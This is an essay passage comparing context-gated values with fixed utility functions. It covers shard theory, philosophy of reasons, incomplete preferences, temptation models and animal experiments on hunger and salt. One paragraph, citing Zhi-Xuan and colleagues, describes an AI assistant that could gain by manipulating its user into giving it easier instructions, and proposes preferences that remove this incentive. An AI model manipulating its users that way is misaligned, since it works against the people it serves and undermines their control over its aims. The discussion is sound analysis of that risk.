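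Removal can also mislead. Depression can take away interest in both food and company, but this doesn't show that they were a single value, since both may depend on something like energy or mood. The result also depends on how a part is removed. When components are multiplied, setting the food score to 0 makes every evening worthless, whereas setting it to 1 makes the choice depend on company alone. An experimenter who set it to 0 might conclude that the agent had only one value. Removal still seems the best of the three tests for studying the mechanism, and researchers can do something similar on a trained network. The agent's reasons may be a better guide to what it will do when circumstances change. All three tests need information that the utility function doesn't contain.

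### When one consideration changes the force of another

Moral philosophers have a similarly structured dispute over whether the considerations for and against an act add up, though they ask what a person ought to do rather than what motivates that person.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacks a common way of arguing from pairs of cases. James Rachels had described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does it, and the other finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Neither seems morally worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this assumes killing makes the same difference in every case. For illustration, an act might be as wrong as its worst feature, with malice scoring 10, killing 6 and letting die 2. Both men's acts would then score 10, even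 though killing would be worse than letting die when there is no malice.

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, puts the point algebraically. Each factor scores 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, each has a fixed weight, and one should act if the weighted total isn't negative. In an example adapted from John Horty, heat alone or rain alone is a reason not to go for a run, but the rain makes the heat more bearable. In Keeling's version, one should run if it is both hot and raining or neither. With weights h and r, the two cases in which one should stay in require

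h − r < 0

r − h < 0,

which can't both hold. The difficulty disappears if we add a term for the product of the two scores, just as multiplying captured the wine drinker's preferences.

Keeling grants that a defender of addition can answer this case by saying that heat and rain weren't the real reasons. He thinks a different problem is more serious. In some cases either of two reasons is enough to justify an act, and in others both are needed. If the two factors have equal weight, one present and one absent cancel exactly. Either reason is then enough if a total of zero justifies the act, and both are needed if it doesn't, so no single rule covers both kinds of case. Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the additive model avoids this problem. The problem is less serious for utility functions, because the threshold for acting is the utility of the alternative, which can differ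 from one choice to the next.

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan, holding that a consideration can be a reason in one case, no reason in another, and a reason for the opposite in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. Its humour is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it. A sombre mood may strengthen that reason, but if the remark is offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it.

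This resembles a value switching on and off, but a fixed function can describe it. Let a, o and s be 1 if the audience is receptive, the remark offensive and the mood sombre, and 0 otherwise. If humour is normally worth 3, its contribution is

3 · a · (1 − o) · (1 + s),

which is 3 with a receptive audience, 6 if the mood is also sombre, and 0 if the remark is offensive. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, make this kind of reply to Dancy. Reasons may depend on context, but the dependence can still follow a rule. Weirich's *Separability* has a similar case outside morality, in which more wealth is better for someone with good security and worse for someone without it, because the publicity attracts kidnappers. The value of the whole is still a function of the values of wealth and security.

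The reply doesn't make Dancy's distinction empty, because disabling a reason and outweighing it can lead to different choices. Suppose an offensive joke has a total value of −2. The humour might be outweighed, counting for 3 while the offence counts for −5, or it might be disabled, counting for 0 while the offence counts for −2. If the joke becomes twice as funny, the total rises to 1 in the first case and stays at −2 in the second. To see the difference, one has to vary the reason that may be disabled, which here is the humour.

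Dancy could still object that the formula is an accident, with no principle behind it. His opponents answer that whether it is an accident depends on what makes things good or bad, not on whether reasons interact. Others prefer to count the humour, the audience and the mood as parts of one larger reason, much as the context can be included in the description of an outcome. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that such large reasons may hardly ever occur twice. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples aren't ultimate reasons. On this view, humour matters only because of something more basic, such as the pleasure it gives, and the more basic thing may count the same way every time. Applying this view to an agent's values raises the problem of where to stop again.

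### Values with no exchange rate

A more serious objection to a single utility function is that some values may not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. A standard test is to improve one option slightly, say by adding £100 a year to the income abroad. If the two options had been equally good, the person would now prefer to move. If the person still prefers neither, no pair of numbers can represent the two options, because one number must be higher or the two must be equal.

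Such preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can still assign a higher expected utility to any lottery the agent prefers to another, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a *set* of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences fully, if the preferences meet the usual conditions apart from completeness. The agent then finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

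Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security. Moving scores 0 for freedom and 9 for security, or 9.5 for security with the extra money. One function in the set gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

| | Stay | Move | Move with £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom at 0.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Freedom at 0.3 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 6.65 |

Both functions rank moving with the £100 above moving without it, but they differ on whether moving is better than staying. Each is an ordinary sum of two parts. The person has definite views about freedom and about security but no rate of exchange between them.

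John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, interprets the functions as members of a committee. In his example, an agent won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse. One member of the committee wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto a trade. If there are finitely many outcomes, such a committee can represent any preferences that don't go round in circles. Wentworth recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that he was trying to work out the utility function of the world's financial markets, and argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own. The distribution of wealth among the traders depends on past trades and affects which trades they will accept next.

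As with Leo, the split isn't unique. Adding a third committee member who cares about the average of the other two would change nothing, since this member agrees whenever both of the others do. So we can't find the number of values by counting members. Even the smallest committee that works can have more or fewer members than the agent has values. An agent with ten values and a fixed rate of exchange between them needs only one member, while someone who cares only about health may need two if they can't compare a longer life with a more active one.

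Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and they conclude that utility functions are at best approximate. They propose a model with three stages. First, a separate procedure evaluates the options under each value. The second stage combines these evaluations where it can, in a way that may depend on context, and leaves some pairs of options unranked. A decision procedure then acts on the result. The model keeps the values distinct even when the agent has no difficulty choosing, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that habit may bypass some of the stages.

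### Incomplete preferences and changing contexts

An agent can have incomplete preferences without having context-gated values. The would-be emigrant may care about freedom and security to the same degree every day, whatever is in the news, and still be unable to rank the two countries. The members of Wentworth's committee don't switch on or off either, since each has a fixed utility function and a permanent veto.

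An agent can also have context-gated values without any gaps. In the neighbour's first model of Mara, hunger changes only the value of a good meal, and she can rank her options whether she is hungry or full. If the numbers are also comparable across the two states, she has a reason to skip lunch before a good dinner, because it will then be worth 8 instead of 2.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about AI assistants. Let an assistant's reward R(s, c) depend on the state s and on a context c, such as the user's current instruction, and let its utility be the total over time:

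U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …

The assistant pursues different aims under different instructions. But it can also compare the instructions themselves, so it has an incentive to manipulate the user into giving it easier ones. To avoid this, they suggest preferences that are complete only among histories with the same contexts at the same times, with gaps between any other pair of histories. Such an assistant would have both context-dependent aims and incomplete preferences, though they say it remains unclear how to build one at scale.

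A fixed committee and context-dependent interests can be hard to tell apart in practice. The agent that keeps whichever pizza it has might have a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, or holding a pizza might increase its interest in that topping. Both explanations predict that it will refuse to trade, even for a slightly larger pizza of the other kind. A better test would change a cue and leave the pizzas as they are. If the smell of pepperoni makes an agent with a mushroom pizza trade for a pepperoni one, its interest in pepperoni depends on the context, which a fixed committee can't explain.

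## What does independent activation add to a sum of parts?

If a smell can change which pizza an agent takes, then the weights in its utility function can't all be fixed. In its general form, an additive utility function is

U(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is how well the outcome x does on value i and wᵢ is that value's weight. To let values switch on and off, we can replace each weight with a gate, a number that depends on the context c:

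V(x, c) = g₁(c)·u₁(x) + g₂(c)·u₂(x) + … + gₙ(c)·uₙ(x).

A value whose gate is 0 has no influence on the choice, and a larger gate means more influence. Independent activation means that each gate can change while the others stay the same. Pope and Turner described shard theory in words, so this formula is only one way to make it precise.

Within a single context the gates are constant, so V is an ordinary additive utility function. The two formulas differ only when the context changes. An agent with fixed weights who prefers x to y does so in every context, while an agent with gates may prefer x in one context and y in another.

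The gated formula doesn't allow every pattern of reversals, though. If no gate is negative, an option that does worse on every value never wins. And if there are only two values, all the reversals between two contexts must go the same way. Suppose one dish is tastier by t points and another is healthier by h points. The tastier dish wins when

g(taste) / g(health) > h / t.

A change of context that raises the left-hand side can make someone switch from healthier dishes to tastier ones, but not from a tastier dish to a healthier one elsewhere on the menu.

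The formula also requires that a context scale a whole component at once. If hunger doubles the gate for food, it doubles both the difference between steak and soup and the difference between soup and bread. Someone who prefers steak when full and bread when hungry must have more than one value affecting their choice of food.

### What choices reveal about the gates

If we multiply every gate in a context by ten, every option's total becomes ten times as large, and the same option still has the highest total. We can therefore infer only the ratios between the gates from choices.

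This makes independent activation hard to observe. Suppose that after Mara misses lunch, food counts twice as much to her, relative to company, as it did before. Hunger may have doubled her interest in food or halved her interest in company, leaving the other interest unchanged. If food and company are all she cares about, the two explanations predict the same choices.

A third value, such as money, can help show which of Mara's interests hunger has changed. Suppose hunger doesn't affect how much she cares about money. If it has doubled her interest in food, she will pay twice as much as before for a good meal and the same taxi fare to her friend's. If it has halved her interest in company, she will pay the same for the meal and half the fare. But this test depends on the assumption about money, because she would also pay twice as much for the meal and the same fare if hunger had halved her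 interest in both company and money. With n values, choices give us only n − 1 ratios, so we always need some outside reason to treat one of the gates as fixed.

How hard an agent works can provide the missing information. Suppose effort e brings a benefit of g·e and has a disutility of e²/2. The best effort is then e = g, so an agent whose gates all double will make the same choices but work twice as hard for them. This also assumes that the disutility of effort is fixed.

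Values that switch off completely are an exception. If Mara's gate for food is 0, she is indifferent between a good meal and a plain one whenever the company is the same, and we can check her interest in company the same way. We can therefore observe each value switching on and off separately, even if there are only two. In practice, a gate of 0 is hard to tell from a very small one, because even a very small one breaks a tie.

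### The sweets aisle

Omar is in a supermarket, and the shortest way to the till runs through the sweets aisle. Buying a bag of sweets scores 3 for sweetness and −2 for health, and buying nothing scores 0 for both. His gate for health is always 1. His gate for sweetness is 0.5 outside the aisle and 1 inside it, where he can see the sweets. Buying is therefore worth

0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5 outside the aisle

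1 × 3 − 2 = +1 inside it.

If Omar knows himself well, he expects to buy the sweets once he is in the aisle. By his current gates, the short route is then worth −0.5. He therefore takes a detour worth −0.2, and would take any detour worth more than −0.5. If he wrongly expects to resist, he takes the short route and buys the sweets.

No fixed utility function over the outcomes "sweets" and "no sweets" can reproduce this behaviour. The detour requires the utility of "no sweets" to be more than 0.2 higher than that of "sweets", while the purchase inside the aisle requires "sweets" to have the higher utility.

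If we used V itself as a utility function over pairs of an outcome and a context, buying sweets inside the aisle would be worth 1, more than anything else Omar can do. He should then go out of his way to get into the aisle, just as Mara had a reason to skip lunch before a good dinner. But Omar judges later outcomes by the gates he has now, while someone who goes for a walk to work up an appetite uses the gates they will have by then. People do both, and the gated formula alone doesn't determine which an agent will do.

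### Bidding and grading

Pope and Turner draw a sharper contrast between values and utility functions. They describe values as bidding for options. When a child's value for juice is active, it makes plans that lead to juice more likely, by an amount that depends on the context. They see a utility function as giving options constant grades.

If the bid from value i for option x is gᵢ(c)·uᵢ(x), and the option with the highest total bid wins, the result is the same as grading every option by V. Bidding then differs from grading only in that the bids change with the context, and perhaps in that bidding also affects which options come up at all.

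David Udell sees no conflict between shards and utility functions. In *Shard Theory* (2022), he argues that shards are factored utility functions, the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited computing power. A ranking of all possible worlds is too big for a brain to store, but the brain can approximate it with a few shards, each a term tied to something the agent can perceive.

Udell's reading fits some gates very well. When Mara chooses her breakfast alone, company contributes the same amount to every option, so she can ignore it without affecting her choice. If gates closed only when a value contributed equally to every option, V and U would always select the same option, and gating would just be a way to compute a fixed sum with less computation.

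Omar's gate for sweetness isn't like this, because the same three points of sweetness are at stake inside the aisle and outside it. Udell allows for such cases, since he expects an agent to resemble a maximiser of one blended utility function only in the limit where its shards negotiate perfectly. Short of that, someone might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. As with Omar's detour, their other values keep the desire for drink inactive by steering them away from anything to do with alcohol, but when they come across some anyway, that desire takes over. The factored utility function therefore describes an ideal that an agent may be close to or far from, and Pope and Turner's contrast matters more the further the agent is from that ideal.

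Pope has since given grading a larger role. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said human values consist of a bias in which plans come to mind and preferences that rank plans and outcomes. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her to safety. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. The preferences then rank plans that are already mostly acceptable, and they can also prompt people to improve those plans.

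Context might also affect choice by changing which options an agent thinks of. Let K(c) be the set of options the agent thinks of in context c, and suppose the agent picks the option in K(c) with the highest fixed utility U. Someone who buys sweets only when they see them may like sweets equally everywhere and not think of them at other times. But Omar thinks of the sweets before he reaches the aisle and judges that he is better off without them. With a fixed U, he would make the same judgement in the aisle. So his detour on one day and his purchase on a later day, when he had no time to go round, are together better evidence for a gate than the purchase alone.

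The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that many plans come to mind out of habit or because they are easy, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that what we call values are mainly the parts of our planning that we and the people around us endorse. Someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that reversed this by improving their JavaScript, but they would mind ceasing to be a good person. Endorsement is a separate criterion from activation, so by Pope's test, Omar's craving might have a gate and still not be one of his values in the full sense.

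### Absorbing the context

The best reply on behalf of utility functions is to absorb the context into the description of the outcomes.

Sometimes this gives a better explanation than gates do. Animals that refuse very salty water when they have enough sodium may drink it eagerly when they are short of it. Suppose the ideal level of sodium in the body is 10, and utility falls with the square of the distance from it:

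u = −(level + drink − 10)².

A salty drink adds 6 to the animal's salt level. At a level of 4, the drink raises utility from −36 to 0, and at a level of 10, it lowers utility from 0 to −36, so the animal's preference reverses although the utility function stays the same. The function isn't additive in state and drink, because the drink's contribution depends on the state. The function also makes a new prediction, that the animal will be indifferent to the drink at a level of 7, where utility is −9 with or without it.

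A gate on a single liking or disliking for salt couldn't produce this reversal, since a dislike multiplied by a positive number is still a dislike. Explaining it with gates requires two values, such as a constant dislike of the taste, which scores −1, and an interest in sodium, which scores 2 and has a gate that opens when the body runs short. A fixed desire for the right level of sodium is a simpler explanation.

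Omar's case is harder to explain with constant preferences, because the aisle changes nothing in his body that would make sweets better for him. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) nevertheless do so in *Temptation and Self-Control*. In their example, a woman who isn't hungry in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch, but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant so that hamburgers aren't on the menu, or go elsewhere and resist the craving.

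Gul and Pesendorfer therefore let the agent have preferences over menus as well as over meals. A function u gives the value of each item when it is the only one available, and a function v measures how tempting it is. The utility of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over the items on the menu. The agent chooses the item with the highest u + v. If it isn't the most tempting item, the agent also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference in v between the most tempting item and the chosen one.

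For Omar, let buying sweets have u = −0.5 and v = 1.5, and let buying nothing have 0 for both. In the aisle, u + v is 1 for buying and 0 for not buying, so he buys. The aisle as a whole is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The other route is worth 0 minus the 0.2 for the detour, so he takes the detour. These preferences can be written as one ranking:

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| Omar takes the detour and has no sweets | −0.2 |
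| He goes through the aisle and buys sweets | −0.5 |
| He goes through the aisle and resists | −1.5 |

This table stays the same when he enters the aisle. He prefers the detour to buying, but once there, he buys because resisting would be worse still. The numbers come from the gated formula. Buying outside the aisle has a value of −0.5, and the aisle adds (1 − 0.5) × 3 = 1.5 to that.

The two models still differ about sweets that Omar would resist. Suppose the aisle has only a less healthy kind, which scores 3 for sweetness and −4 for health. The gated formula gives buying them a value of −1 even inside the aisle, so he won't buy any and has no reason to go round. In the temptation model, u is −2.5 and v is 1.5. He again buys nothing, but resisting lowers his utility by 1.5, so he would accept a detour that lowered it by up to 1.5 to avoid having to resist.

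The experiment with the less healthy sweets would show whether resisting makes Omar worse off, but not whether he has a fixed utility function, because a fixed function over menus could fit either result. Gul and Pesendorfer also cover agents who never resist. Such an agent picks whatever is most tempting but judges the menu by that item's value for u. If v is Omar's whole ranking inside the aisle, this version agrees with the gated formula about both kinds of sweets. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that it has the same implications for behaviour as a model that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, in which the agent's preferences really change over time.

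Whether Omar's preferences change matters for judging his welfare. If they change, removing the sweets from the shop is good for him by his present preferences but bad for him by those he has in the aisle, and Strotz's model gives no way to decide which count. If his preferences are constant, removing the sweets makes him better off.

Gul and Pesendorfer's result about units resembles the earlier point about ratios. If an agent sometimes resists temptation at some loss of utility, then apart from special cases, u and v share a common unit, and one can compare the strength of a temptation with the value of what it spoils. If the agent never resists, the unit of v is arbitrary, so doubling all of Omar's gates inside the aisle would not change what he does. If Omar does sometimes resist, the loss from resisting acts as the extra consideration that fixes the scale, because he will give something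 up to avoid it.

The temptation model also makes predictions that could turn out false. It assumes that the combination of two menus ranks somewhere between them, a condition called set betweenness. The reason is that only the most tempting item matters, so a second bag of the same sweets makes the aisle no worse. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up or occur at random, but leave these possibilities out to stay close to standard theory. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009), a reply to their paper, argues that set betweenness excludes too many kinds of temptation.

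The model also predicts that Omar's choice depends only on u + v, whatever else is on the shelf. Suppose a shelf offers fruit, which scores 1 for sweetness and 1 for health, and biscuits, which score 4 and −1. If the gate multiplies sweetness by 0.5, the fruit wins by 1.5 to 1. Now the shop adds a cake that scores 5 and −4, and seeing it raises Omar's gate to 1. The biscuits then get 3, the fruit 2 and the cake 1, so Omar switches from fruit to biscuits because of a cake he doesn't buy. Gul and Pesendorfer's main model rules this out, but they show that such switches can occur in a more complicated version, which drops one of their axioms and lets items differ in how susceptible they make the agent to temptation.

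### How freely may outcomes be described?

A defender of fixed utility functions could also respond to the cake example by treating "biscuits when there is cake" and "biscuits when there is no cake" as different outcomes. But if this is always allowed, no behaviour can count against the theory, because we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximises utility no matter what it does.

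The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for theories of rationality. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares two examples. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet they make sense. They are no longer circular if we distinguish staying at home as a coward from staying at home without cowardice.

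Herb wants only a good return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of his feelings about each pairing. We can remove this circle in the same way, by distinguishing "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". The method works for any circle.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues against the view that no single preference can be irrational, though some combinations of preferences are. If any combination can be made consistent by redescribing the outcomes, then on this view no preferences are irrational. Filipović notes that this problem is usually considered less serious for theories that only describe behaviour. But these theories face a related problem, because a function that would have fitted any behaviour gives us no reason to expect one behaviour rather than another.

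Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes when some difference between them would justify a preference, and otherwise to treat them as the same outcome. Avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, so Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Herb's two ways of owning Fiat shares bring the same return, so they count as the same outcome. The salty drink clearly counts as a different outcome when the body lacks sodium, because the sodium then has a different effect.

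The rule's implications for Omar depend on how the aisle affects him. If resisting the sweets is unpleasant, going home without them after a struggle is worse than going home without them by the quiet route, so the table with three utilities is legitimate. But if resisting wouldn't be unpleasant, and the aisle only makes sweetness count for more in his decision, then going home without sweets is the same outcome by either route, apart from the length of the walk. The rule forbids any further distinction between the two. Without one, no fixed utility function can fit both the detour and the purchase, and gates describe Omar better.

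Filipović doubts that anyone can apply the rule without already knowing which preferences are rational. In his variation on Broome's example, Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a trip to the mountains. If feeling silly is reason enough to distinguish two outcomes, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings is not. Applying the rule seems to require a list of approved feelings. If the list leaves out something Maurice cares about, he may wonder why he should follow the rule.

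Two other proposals leave more to the agent. James Dreier accepts a redescription if the agent's preferences also remain consistent in hypothetical comparisons, such as between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice. Mamou (2020) requires the description to include everything relevant to the agent from the start. Filipović objects that Herb could pass either test, because he could have the required hypothetical preferences and the pairings are relevant to him. Filipović concludes that it may be better not to redescribe outcomes at all and to accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

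We can describe an agent without settling which preferences are rational, by asking whether the agent cares about the difference. Dietrich and List do this when they distinguish the guest who declines the last apple from the person whose surroundings make them diet-conscious. Dreier's hypothetical comparisons are useful evidence. For example, we could ask Omar whether he would rather go home empty-handed past the sweets or by a quiet route of the same length. If he doesn't mind which, resisting the sweets probably doesn't have the negative value that it has in the table.

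Omar's choices alone may not answer the question. In the original example he never resists, so any utility below −0.5 for resisting would reproduce his behavior. Gul and Pesendorfer likewise acknowledge that if an agent prefers one item on a menu to two others, no experiment can determine how the agent ranks choosing either of those two from that menu. The −1.5 has to come from other cases, such as the less healthy sweets that Omar would pay to avoid.

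Another difficulty is that the way an agent describes outcomes may itself express its values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She no longer believes that meat and dairy must be kept apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" Someone with the same tastes who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different lunch. Aronowitz argues that although Masha's explicit values have changed, her old values survive in how she divides up the possibilities.

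If this is right, absorbing the context can move context-dependent values from the utilities into the list of outcomes instead of removing them from the theory. A context could also affect Masha by changing which question she asks, without changing how much she cares about anything. Aronowitz restricts her claim to agents with limited computing power, who have to simplify the world to plan. The choice of question might make no difference to an ideal agent that considered every possibility in full detail.

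### What the gates add

If the aim is only to reproduce choices, gates improve on a fixed sum when outcomes are described without the route, the menu or the cues in view. Omar's two choices about sweets, for example, fit the gated formula but no set of fixed weights. If the descriptions may include those details, a fixed function can reproduce the choices equally well, though it will often not be additive.

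The gated formula and the model with self-control describe different mechanisms. The first implies that something in Omar responds more strongly to sweetness inside the aisle while his concern for health stays the same. The second implies that he wants the same things throughout and finds it hard to resist sweets. One could test for this difference by leaving the smell of sweets in an aisle that has sold out of them. Omar would have no sweets to resist there, but if the smell opens the gate, he should still become more likely to choose biscuits over fruit on the next shelf. A fixed function could also fit that result by counting biscuits in a sweet-smelling aisle as a separate outcome. The question would then be whether he cares about the smell itself or it only changes how much he cares about sweetness.

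Gates are most useful for prediction. Suppose the shop starts to sell a pastry in the aisle that scores 4 for sweetness and −3 for health. The gates we inferred from the sweets make it worth −1 outside and +1 inside, so we should expect Omar to buy one if he goes in, and to accept a detour of up to 1 to stay out. A list of utilities for "sweets in the aisle" and "sweets elsewhere" contains no number for pastries. The temptation model makes the same prediction if we compute its v from sweetness, as before. Both models can make this prediction because they apply the same component, and the same change in its weight, to every sweet thing.

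To predict Omar's behaviour in a new place, we also need to know what opens the gate. If the sight of sweets opens it, a display by the till should have the same effect as the aisle, and sweets in a closed cupboard should have none. If we can say only that the gate opens whenever he buys sweets, we have redescribed his purchases and can't predict new ones.

Gates can therefore become as empty as unrestricted redescription. If we gave an agent a separate value for every situation it has ever been in, with a gate that opens only there, the formula would fit any behavior. Pope and Turner use an invented bias, timidity around sunflowers, to show why their theory doesn't permit this. A value for timidity with a gate that sunflowers open would account for the bias, but shard theory ties each gate to past reinforcement, and hardly anyone has been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers. If people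 turned out to be timid around them anyway, that would be evidence against the theory.

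## What do hunger, satiety and food cues show?

Hunger and thirst are convenient triggers to study because an experimenter can raise or lower them and see what else changes. A fixed utility function can account for them by treating soup when hungry and soup when full as different outcomes, but the agent must then want the soup equally whenever the soup and the bodily state are the same. A smell or sound can then matter only as information about what food is coming or how to get it.

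### Satiety and devaluation

Barbara Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, asked 32 people to rate the taste of eight foods, gave them one of the eight for lunch, then asked them to rate all eight again. Liking fell more for the food they had just eaten than for the others. In a second experiment, the changes in liking correlated with how much people ate of each food in a surprise second course.

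A utility function of energy alone would not predict this, because it implies that a full stomach makes every food less attractive to the same degree. The function must also depend on what the person has eaten recently. The value of the second course then depends on the first, so the function can't be a sum with one term for each course, but the function itself need not change.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, also in 1981, studied whether rats press a lever because they want what it produces. Their rats worked for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. When the lever came back, it delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that the pellets had become unpleasant. Rats made ill after eating the pellets they had worked for still pressed less than rats made ill after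 eating the free ones. A fixed function predicts this too, if a pellet the rat associates with illness counts as a worse outcome.

The prediction fails after long training. In 1982 Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that had made 500 did not. The usual explanation is that pressing has become a habit, in which the lever itself is attractive and the rat no longer thinks of the pellet. How far this extends to people is unclear. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such habits in human volunteers.

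Satiety also changes the brain's response to cues. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained male rats to expect food after a cue and measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. When the rats had eaten their fill, the cue released less dopamine even before they had experienced it with the food they no longer wanted. It made no difference whether they were full in general or tired of that particular food. So the response to the cue can't depend only on how rewarding the food was in the past.

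### A cue for salt

The clearest case of this is in Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that water about three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into the rat's mouth. A second signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

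The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, although this salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They were as interested in the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

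A fixed utility function explains this well, as it did for the animals whose utility depended on their distance from an ideal sodium level. If the rat remembers that the lever signals salt, the lever should become attractive at once.

The result is much harder for a theory on which a cue's value is an average of past rewards, because every past experience with the salt lever was bad. Such a theory predicts that the rats must taste the salt again and gradually revise their opinion. Robinson and Berridge instead add the effect of the bodily state to the learned value:

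current value = learned value + log κ.

Here κ is 1 in the state the rat trained in, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −2 and the shortage of sodium raises log κ to 5, the lever's value immediately rises to 3. But κ can't apply to everything, since that would have made the third lever attractive as well.

*Reward Bases* (2024) deals with this by learning a separate prediction for each type of reward and weighting each prediction by the animal's current needs:

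V = m(sugar) · V(sugar) + m(salt) · V(salt).

The salt lever always predicts the same amount of salt. If m(salt) changes from −2 to 3 while m(sugar) stays the same, only the salt lever's value changes. This is the gated formula, except that a gate can now be negative.

The rats' behaviour also looks like independent activation, since their interest in one cue rose sharply while their interest in another, the sugar lever, didn't change. The lack of change is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rats already approached the sugar lever so often that there may have been little room for an increase.

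The experiment is awkward for shard theory, and readers raised it in reply to Pope and Turner's essay. Nothing good had ever followed the salt lever, so no rat had been rewarded for approaching it. By the standard Pope and Turner set with their sunflower example, an attraction that was never rewarded counts against the theory. The same readers also pointed to mammals that avoid the young of their own species until pregnancy hormones take effect, then care for their first litter as soon as it is born.

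There are two ways to defend the theory. One is to look for a history of reward that the experimenters overlooked. Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, points out that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that some of their feed must have tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they need it. He thinks this is worth checking but not the most likely explanation.

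The other defence is to accept that some of the mechanism is innate. Byrnes holds that the learning part of the brain predicts the taste of salt whenever the lever appears, while older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine whether salt is currently desirable. The injections change that evaluation but not the prediction. Accepting this means giving up the claim that reward alone determines when a value is active, at least for basic bodily needs, but values could still switch on and off in response to their own triggers. The experiment therefore counts more against shard theory's account of learning than against context-gated values.

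### Reward as a return to a set point

The best single-function account of such results comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Their model starts from homeostasis, the body's tendency to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near an ideal level, or set point. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances of these quantities from their set points. The animal's drive is

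D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after.

The underlying utility function is −D, which never changes. Reward is the difference between its values at two moments.

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers. An animal that lacks 3 units of food and nothing else has a drive of √81 = 9. A meal of 2 units leaves it 1 unit short, with a drive of 1, so the meal's reward is 8. The same meal has a different reward at other levels of hunger:

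| Food deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Hunger appears to turn up the value of food, and satiety appears to turn it off. This description is nearly right for small portions. Keramati and Gutkin show that the reward is then roughly the portion's size multiplied by a number that grows with the deficit, so the number acts like a gate. When the deficit is 3, the number is 6, so a portion of 0.1 should be worth about 0.6, close to the exact figure of 0.59.

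The fixed gate and the homeostatic model give different values for large portions. With a gate fixed at 6, a portion of 3 would be worth 18 and a portion of 6 would be worth 36. In the homeostatic model they are worth 9 and 0, because the larger portion takes the animal as far above its set point as it was below. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing the prediction that a portion's value first rises with its size and then falls. The animal would have to take the whole portion, since otherwise it could leave what it didn't want.

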